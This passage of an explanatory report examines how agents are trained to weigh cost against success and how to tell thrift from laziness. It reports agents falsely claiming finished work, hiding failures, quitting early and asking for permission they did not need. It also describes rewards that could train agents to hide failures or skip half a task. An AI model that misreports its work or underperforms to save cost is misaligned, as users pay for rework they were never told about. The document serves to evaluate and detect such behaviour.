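| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls (before its collapse) | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

The 9-billion-parameter model with the "low" tag had the largest reduction in calls, at 58.6%. Its success rate was 0.4 points lower, which is well within chance, but a test of 165 questions could easily miss a real loss of a few points. In the other five cases, the model made fewer calls and succeeded more often.

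More than half of that 58.6% reduction came from runs that had previously continued to the limit of 20 calls. Before training, 15.6% of runs reached the limit, and nearly all of them ended in a wrong answer. With the "low" tag, 1.4% reached it. Much of the reduction therefore came from failing sooner, which is worth a lot to someone who pays for failed runs. But a language model labelled 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

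With fewer calls, the 9-billion-parameter model also read 67% fewer tokens per question, counting those it re-read. This drop was larger than the drop in calls because the agent no longer carried useless results from turn to turn.

Before training, adding the "low" tag to the 9-billion-parameter model's prompt cut its calls only from 8.3 to 7.0 and lowered its success rate by about three points. After training, the model made 3.4 calls with the same tag. This is the best evidence here that training can teach a model to follow a spending instruction that otherwise has little effect.

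The results were weaker on four other question sets, most of which need only two pieces of information. The 4-billion and 27-billion models kept their success rates while making fewer calls. The 9-billion model did worse on all four sets, and on one its success rate with the "low" tag fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

The reward may have encouraged this. Although no failure can outscore a success, a less reliable method can still earn a higher average reward. Under the "low" tag, leaving out the small credit for failures, a two-call method that is right 60% of the time would average about 0.79, while an eight-call method that is right 90% of the time would average about 0.49. Few people would accept 30 more wrong answers in every hundred to save six web searches per question.

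CARE-PO also needs a successful run to learn from and tasks whose answers a program can check. Ye and colleagues tested it only on question answering.

### Charging for money and delay

CARE-PO counts calls, so it penalizes a free file lookup as much as a paid search. In *MemPilot*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead penalize the dollars and seconds spent. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long records of past conversations. The model can look in a cheap compressed copy of the record or pay for one of 12 other models to read parts of the original.

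The cost of a run is the number of tokens each model reads and writes, multiplied by that model's price. Actual delays vary with network traffic, so the reward uses an estimate for each request:

delay = fixed delay + a × input tokens + b × output tokens

The researchers measured the fixed delay, a and b for each model. By these figures, a request to Claude Haiku 4.5 with 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output takes about 3.6 seconds and costs 0.3 cents. The same request to Llama 3.1 8B takes 1.5 seconds and costs about 0.01 cents. When several requests run at once, only the time of the slowest counts, as it would for a waiting user.

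Each attempt gets separate advantages for quality, cost and delay, which training adds together using chosen weights. The cost advantage also applies to wrong answers, so training now penalizes long failed attempts. To stop the agent from saving money by doing nothing, training also penalizes attempts that never consult the record and gives them no credit for low cost.

However, the method is flawed because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the dollar amounts. If two of four attempts cost $1.00 and the other two cost $1.02, the cheaper pair gets the same cost advantage as it would if the other two had cost $5. Although the reward starts from real prices, the agent learns only which attempts were relatively cheap.

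The results show how far this can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained versions that favour quality, balance or low cost. On WorldMemArena, a benchmark with about 55 questions per conversation, they got these results with one of the two models used to write the final answers:

| Version | Correct answers | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 63% | 5.1 cents |
| Balanced | 50% | 1.3 cents |
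| Low cost | 15% | 0.7 cents |

Moving from the balanced version to the cheapest one saves 0.6 cents and loses about 19 correct answers, a trade no plausible user would want. The balanced version did much better on another benchmark, Mem-Gallery, where it cost a third as much as the quality version and scored only 1.5 points lower.

Prices can also depend on what the agent did earlier. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DialRouter, a system that chooses which model should answer each message in a conversation. Its reward includes the discount providers give on cached text, which a customer loses by switching models. If a 20,000-token conversation has been with a model that charges $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, staying with that model costs 1 cent for re-reading the conversation. Switching to a model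 that charges $2 per million input tokens costs 4 cents, because the new model has nothing in its cache. The switch may still save money if the conversation goes on long enough, so DialRouter learns from simulations of complete conversations.

### Holding average spending to a budget

Instead of choosing λ, a developer can choose how much the agent may spend on average and let training find the λ that achieves it. This is the Lagrangian method. The aim is to make the average reward J_R as high as possible while keeping the average cost J_C at or below a limit δ, which training does by solving

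min over λ ≥ 0, max over the agent's behaviour: J_R − λ(J_C − δ)

λ rises while the agent's average spending is over the limit and falls while it is under. Say the limit is $2 per run and each update changes λ by 0.05 for every dollar the average is above or below it. If the agent averages $3, λ goes from 0 to 0.05. If the average then drops to $2.60, λ rises to 0.08. If that brings the average down to $2, λ stays where it is. The developer can then use λ to check whether the limit is reasonable. At 0.08 per dollar, a success counts as much as $12.50 of spending. If the users' jobs are worth far more than that, the limit is too tight.

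This simple rule tends to overshoot, like a heater that stays on until the room is too hot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) used a PID controller, which engineers use to hold machines at a set temperature or speed. The controller adjusts λ based on the current overspending, the total so far and how quickly the overspending is changing.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, applied this to an agent that handles complaints about food deliveries. The agent can offer a customer a voucher, and the researchers wanted it to do so in no more than 30% of conversations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways:

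| Treatment of vouchers in training | Conversations with a voucher | Customer satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Penalty adjusted by the PID controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The controller came closest to the limit but slightly exceeded it. On an easier set of customers, the same model gave vouchers in 34.6% of conversations. The comparison with a fixed penalty is weak evidence because a smaller fixed penalty might also have produced a rate near 30%. The differences in satisfaction are not much larger than the variation between repeated tests. A language model simulated the customers and also supplied the satisfaction scores used in training.

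The company pays for these vouchers, so a stricter limit saves it money but leaves a customer whose dinner arrived cold worse off. The same mathematics would work for the user's tokens if the developer set the limit according to the user's budget instead of the company's.

An average limit also doesn't protect individual users. If 99 runs cost $1 each and one costs $101, the average is $2, so users would still need a cap on each run. And if the agent's average cost falls well below the limit, λ drops to zero and training no longer penalizes spending.

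### Whose prices the rewards use

| Method | What the reward charges for | Does it use real prices? |
|---|---|---|
| MAO-ARAG | Tokens, extra rounds and searches | For tokens, rescaled to between 0 and 1 |
| OTC-PO | Tool calls | No |
| CARE-PO | Tool calls, repeated calls and missing evidence | No |
| MemPilot | Tokens and estimated delay | Yes, but the size of the difference is lost in training |
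| DialRouter | Tokens, with cached ones cheaper | Yes |
| *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* | Vouchers | No, it counts vouchers, whatever their value |

One advantage of counting calls or tokens is that the reward doesn't go out of date when prices change. Penalties on reasoning length, like the one De Sabbata and colleagues used, are an older version of the same idea, and Ye and colleagues point to later work in which users choose how long a model reasons. But length penalties don't account for paid tools, and long reasoning doesn't add to a count of calls.

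Even the methods that use real prices take them from a provider's price list. Those prices are right for a user who pays by the token, but a subscriber needs to know how close they are to their weekly limit, and none of these rewards includes that. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts to individual users. It learns from a person's feedback whether they like clarifying questions, for example, but its cost term is fixed in advance and is the same for everyone.

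Gao and colleagues all work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, so their formula shows how one company has tried to include its own costs. Much less is public about the training of the assistants that most people use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for behaviour and prices for tokens, but these don't show whether the reward includes cost. Their effort settings don't show this either, because a developer can get part of the same effect from instructions alone, as happened when the untrained model was given the "low" tag.

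### Training with the user's own price

None of these methods trains a model to act on a value that the user states in dollars, but a developer could combine parts of them to do so. During training, each prompt would say how much success is worth, with the amount V varying from task to task. The reward would be

reward = S − (money spent + value of the time spent waiting) / V

This is the net benefit from the previous section, divided by V so that expensive jobs don't dominate the training. For the two runs used there, one costing $1 with a 70% chance of success and the other $5 with an 85% chance, and no cost for waiting, it gives

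| Stated value of success | Average reward, $1 run | Average reward, $5 run |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| $40 | 0.675 | 0.725 |

The agent would learn to choose the $1 run for the first user and the $5 run for the second. Training would also count what the user spends on failed runs, so the agent would be penalized for attempting a hopeless task. All the runs in a group should share the same V, and training should subtract the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation, so that a difference of two cents stays small. Training should start counting cost only once the agent can do the work, so that it doesn't learn to quit early.

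CARE-PO's tags suggest that a model can learn to respond to such an instruction, though a tag with two settings is much simpler than a dollar amount. The reward also depends on an accurate check of success. If a repair can pass the tests while covering only half of what the user asked for, the agent will learn to leave out the other half to save money.

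## Telling thrift from doing too little

An agent may run up a small bill because it found a cheap way to fix everything its user asked it to fix, or because it fixed only half. Nobody can tell which from the bill alone.

### What counts as too little

Lazy underperformance means cutting costs by delivering less than the user would have paid for. This depends on how the user weighs cost against success, so the same run can be thrifty for one user and lazy for another. Stopping at the 70% draft patch from the earlier example is thrifty for the user who values success at $20, but does too little for the one who values it at $40.

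In general, an agent that is free to continue does too little if it skips work for which

Δp × V > ΔC + w × Δt

This applies the earlier net-benefit formula to the skipped work, where ΔC is the extra money, Δt is the extra wait, and Δp is the increase in the chance of success that the agent could reasonably have expected when it decided to skip the work. An agent that skips an unpromising search therefore isn't lazy just because the search would have found the answer.

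Most published definitions of doing too little ignore the time and money that more work would take. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling agents' errors, describes "stopping too early" as ending a task before all the logically required steps are done, although nothing has explicitly failed. That covers an agent that never runs the program it wrote, but not one that skips an optional check on which its user would gladly have spent the time or money.

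An agent may also deliver little because it can't do the job, however many resources it uses. It may have reached a limit the user set, in which case the user has already decided the trade-off. Or it may have found that continuing was pointless, stopped, and reported what is left to do.

An honest report doesn't by itself make an early stop reasonable. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max ended a research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but run no experiments. In its closing message, it accurately listed what it had done and said it was ready for the next instruction, but the task was to carry out the whole study alone.

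Token counts are a poor sign of whether a model has thought too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "underthinking" for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing when the question needs it. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) had earlier introduced the word for a different problem, in which models keep switching between ideas without following one through. This can make an answer longer. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), wrong answers in that earlier research used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched ideas 418% more often.

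### The Claude Code case

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort setting of its coding agent, Claude Code, and then raised it again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the company's account. The agent had run at high effort by default since February, when Anthropic released the model Opus 4.6. Users complained that it sometimes thought so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens. In internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter delays on most tasks. It also made users' allowances last longer. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box.

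Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

Both decisions followed user feedback, but the feedback pointed in opposite directions. Users complain about slow answers and about bad ones. These complaints show that some users were dissatisfied, but not how many would accept a longer wait for a better answer.

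What users did with the setting is also hard to interpret. Those who stayed on medium may have been content, may not have noticed the change, or may not have known which level their work needed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that some paying users of Anthropic's desktop products couldn't change the default at the time. So a developer can't conclude that users who stay on a default prefer it.

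The people who complained in public weren't a representative sample either. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* found the complaints on X, GitHub and Reddit, and mentions a rival explanation, that people had grown used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD. Laurenzo's analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. In those sessions the agent had begun to read less before editing, stop too early and ask for permission it didn't need.

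That is much better evidence than an anecdote, but it covers one group's demanding work. The lower default explains only part of the shift, which began in late February, before the default changed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning without reducing it. From 26 March to 10 April, a separate bug made the model forgetful in some sessions by deleting its earlier reasoning. Nolan quotes a Microsoft researcher who found the agent sloppy even with effort set to maximum, which the lower default can't have caused.

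Medium effort was probably thrifty for a quick edit, but probably too little for a difficult repair when the user would have paid for more thought. Anthropic hasn't published results by task difficulty, so nobody outside the company can say how many users were in each group.

A second attempt to save tokens lowered performance on one test. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

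A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the agent has a 70% chance of solving each. The standard error of the difference between two runs of the test is then

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

so two runs with identical instructions would differ by 3 points or more about three times in ten. Real tests are less noisy than this, because agents solve some tasks every time and others never, but a developer who tries many small economies could still let several such losses through.

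### Agents that stop too soon, and agents that can't stop

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asks agents to build 104 complete Python libraries from written descriptions, with nobody to answer questions. It counts a run as an early stop if the agent declares the work finished within 100 turns. Qwen3-Thinking stopped early in 49.0% of tasks, and its libraries passed 13.8% of the tests on average. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early, and its libraries passed 37.0% on average.

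A fixed number of turns is a crude cutoff, since a very efficient agent could finish properly in 90. Taking more turns also didn't guarantee success. Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns, far more than Claude Sonnet 4's 181, but passed only 22.7% of the tests. Much of the work Claude left undone was beyond its ability, since it passed 53.1% of the tests on the easy libraries and only 16.1% on the hard ones.

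GPT-5 failed differently: in 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished, mostly because it paused to ask whether it should go on. A user could have kept it going with a short reply, but in this test the pause ended the job. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones can work alone for much longer, but a tester still has to distinguish an agent that gives up from one that is waiting for an answer.

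Sometimes an agent tries to save time the user has already agreed to spend. In a case from *InnovatorBench* (2025), an agent had about 21 hours left and was running a training job that needed about 10. It stopped the job to look for a faster method and ended up with a worse result. An agent can also misjudge its limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, the most text it can take in at once. The engineers dealt with this by clearing the window and starting afresh, which suggests the agent could do the remaining work.

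Agents also often make the opposite mistake and keep working when they should stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on software repairs with a planted obstacle. In about half of the conditions, only outside help could remove the obstacle, such as a folder that the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6% of runs in those conditions, the agents gathered enough evidence to show this, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. Stopping early and saying why would have been the thrifty choice in these conditions.

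The researchers then gave the agents a tool for asking a human for help and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that hit the limit fell to 6.7%, and the number of calls after the evidence was available fell to 17.5. But permission to stop also led agents to stop too early in some runs. In ten runs, the agent handed over an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A developer who wants agents to stop sooner therefore has to test them on both temporary and permanent obstacles.

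### Claims of finished work

When an agent stops, the software running it usually assumes the job is done without checking. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed common agent frameworks and found that in several of them, including OpenAI's, a run counts as finished when the model writes an answer and makes no further tool call. Some frameworks also cap turns or spending, but reaching a cap is no evidence that the work is complete.

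Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that agents gave real developers with logs of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported. Some of these errors were small, such as a miscount of files. In a separate group of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

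A false report doesn't always mean the agent skipped work. In one case an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. The user still had to discover the mistake and ask again. On average, sorting out a challenged claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures don't include the time the user spent reading, testing and writing the complaint.

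The share of failed runs that end in a claim of success varies widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models. In nearly half of the failures at a simulated airline and a simulated shop, the agent ended by falsely claiming success, for example by saying it had issued a refund when it hadn't. For a phone company, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was 3%. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone can check them, but the phone company is only one setting and may differ in other ways. By model, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason at length that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

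Language models judged these runs poorly. The best judge scored 0.64 at separating false claims of success from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When comparing two failed runs, the judges tended to rate the one that admitted failure as the bigger failure. Using such a judge as a reward would train agents to hide their failures.

More recent judges do better if they have to compare each claim with the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report, the log and a list of the ways such claims go wrong. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%.

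Admissions of failure seem to need less checking than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

A system can also refuse to accept an agent's claim that its work is complete without evidence. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, required the agent to link every part of its answer to a recorded tool result, which a program then checked. In 66 runs that started from half-finished work, an ordinary controller let 40 end without this support, and the evidence rule let none. The rule added about a quarter of a cent and 2.3 seconds to each run, or less than a cent for each false ending it prevented. But properly supported completions rose only from 92 to 97 out of 132, as the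 rule mostly turned false endings into work that was openly unfinished. The tasks were artificial lookups and sums, and few real jobs come with such a precise list of what the answer must contain.

### What a failure costs the user

Openly unfinished work is worth having, because a failure usually costs less when the user hears about it at once. Take the $1 run that fails 30% of the time and the $5 run that fails 15% of the time. Assume that the user gets a failed job repaired either way, so that only the costs differ. The expected total is

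total = price of the run + chance of failure × cost of repair

If the agent hides a failure, the user may build on the faulty work before noticing the failure. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who complained that in automated work, a drop in quality shows up only three tasks later. Suppose a hidden failure costs the user $30 and one that the agent reports immediately costs $10.

| | $1 run | $5 run |
|---|---|---|
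| Hidden failures, $30 each | $1 + 0.30 × $30 = $10.00 | $5 + 0.15 × $30 = $9.50 |
| Failures reported at once, $10 each | $1 + 0.30 × $10 = $4.00 | $5 + 0.15 × $10 = $6.50 |

Honest reporting can make the cheap run the right choice. The more expensive run is slightly better if the assistant hides its failures, but the cheap run is better by $2.50 if the assistant reports them honestly. On the cheap run, honest reporting saves this user $6 per job, which is more than the price of the expensive run.

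Real agents report some failures and hide others. If the agent reports a share h of its failures, the total cost is $10 − 6h for the cheap run and $9.50 − 3h for the expensive one. The cheap run is therefore better for this user as long as the agent reports more than one failure in six, which most of the models in Advani's customer-service runs probably did. An agent that works less loses this advantage if it also hides its failures. If every failure is hidden in the $1 run and reported in the $5 run, the cheap run costs the user $10.00 in total and the expensive one $6.50.

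### Five checks, in order

These checks can help a tester tell whether a cheaper agent is thrifty or doing too little. The early ones need only a set of tasks and a reliable way to grade them, but the last needs real users.

| Check | Result that suggests thrift | Result that suggests laziness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare success at several budgets | Success holds steady as cost falls | Success falls by more than the saving is worth to the user |
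| 2. Look at hard tasks separately | Hard tasks hold steady too | Easy tasks hide a loss on hard ones |
| 3. Give more budget to runs that stopped | Little improves, or the gain isn't worth its price | Results improve, at a price the user would have paid |
| 4. Compare claimed with verified completion | The agent reports what it left out | The agent claims work that it skipped |
| 5. Count the user's rework | The bill falls and rework doesn't rise | The bill falls but the user's total cost rises |

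For the first check, the tester runs the same tasks at different effort settings or spending limits, several times each. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, did this with 14 jobs such as coding invoices and handling refunds. In 840 runs, two versions of GPT-5.6 did the work as correctly at low effort as at maximum, with about 43% fewer output tokens and in 20% less time, so low effort was thrift on this routine work. Most of the tokens were input, so the bill would have fallen by less than 43%. The saving is about a fifth if output costs five times as much as input and nothing comes from a cache.

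The tester should measure the cost at each effort setting, since the lowest setting isn't always the cheapest. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning switched off as at low effort. Without reasoning, it took about 21 model calls instead of 5.

The second check matters because easy tasks can't reveal whether lower effort makes the work worse. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 got full marks on two programming tasks at all five effort levels, while the cost of one task rose from $1.00 to $4.79. Those results show that higher effort wasted money on these two tasks, but we can learn very little from them about harder ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) pairs a test for overthinking with one for underthinking, so that a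 model can't do well by always thinking little.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested three effort settings on 25 hard software problems, chosen because their known solutions were large and changed several files. The total cost below is the number of problems solved multiplied by the cost per solved problem.

| Model and effort | Solved, out of 25 | Cost per solved problem | Total cost |
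|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, low | 17 | $0.75 | $13 |
| Opus 5, high | 18 | $1.89 | $34 |
| Opus 5, extra high | 16 | $3.62 | $58 |
| Sonnet 5, low | 12 | $1.76 | $21 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 19 | $2.32 | $44 |
| Sonnet 5, extra high | 17 | $3.00 | $51 |

Low effort was thrifty for Opus 5, which solved about as many problems at every setting. For most users of Sonnet 5, it was too little. High effort solved every problem that low effort did and seven more, for about $23 extra, or $3.28 each, and few companies would turn down a hard repair at that price. If the two settings were equally good, a seven-to-none split in either direction would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

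A buyer of Sonnet 5 who chose an effort setting by cost per solved problem would have chosen the wrong one. That cost is lowest at low effort because it includes no penalty for problems left unsolved. An agent that attempted only the easiest jobs would score even better.

In the third check, the tester tells the agent to continue runs that stopped with budget left. If the result improves and the user would have accepted the extra spending, the agent stopped too early. If nothing improves, the job was probably beyond the agent or something was blocking it. When a run stopped because it hit a cap, raising the cap shows what the user lost because of the limit, which isn't the agent's fault.

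A second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, so the tester also needs to rerun the task at the original budget for comparison. When Weinberger and Hozez reran ten problems that one effort setting had solved and another hadn't, both settings solved six of them. But of six problems that Sonnet 5 had solved at extra high effort and not at low, three came out the same way again. In all three, the low-effort run had failed to update every affected part of the program.

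A product can do this routinely by starting at low effort and raising it only after a failure. Sun and colleagues found that this matched or beat the success rate of always using the top setting, at lower cost for most of the proprietary models. Part of that result is automatic, because with a reliable check the product keeps every success from each effort level. Weinberger and Hozez simulated a similar rule that responded to signs of trouble the agent could see, but it didn't improve the balance of cost and success. In another of their experiments, the extra effort rarely started because the visible tests had already passed.

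The fourth check is for those cases. Someone other than the agent should verify a sample of finished jobs with tests the agent hasn't seen, and compare the results with the agent's report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* lists three things to look for: certainty about something the agent never verified, errors that appear in the log but not in the summary, and work that never happened. Instructions to be economical should be tested separately. When Weinberger and Hozez told an agent to work efficiently and stop once the acceptance criteria passed, it did just as well on clearly specified tasks. On a vague one, it failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because it hadn't opened the file that contained the requirements. Without the instruction, it failed in none of five. Five runs are very few, but the mistake is easy to understand, since the agent had met the condition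 for stopping once the visible tests passed.

The last check is to add up the follow-up messages, repairs and repeated runs that users make afterwards, and the minutes they spend on each. Suppose a new version of an agent improves every token count and lowers the average bill per job from $5 to $3, but the user spends another 12 minutes per job on corrections. At $30 an hour, those minutes are worth $6, so the user is $4 worse off per job.
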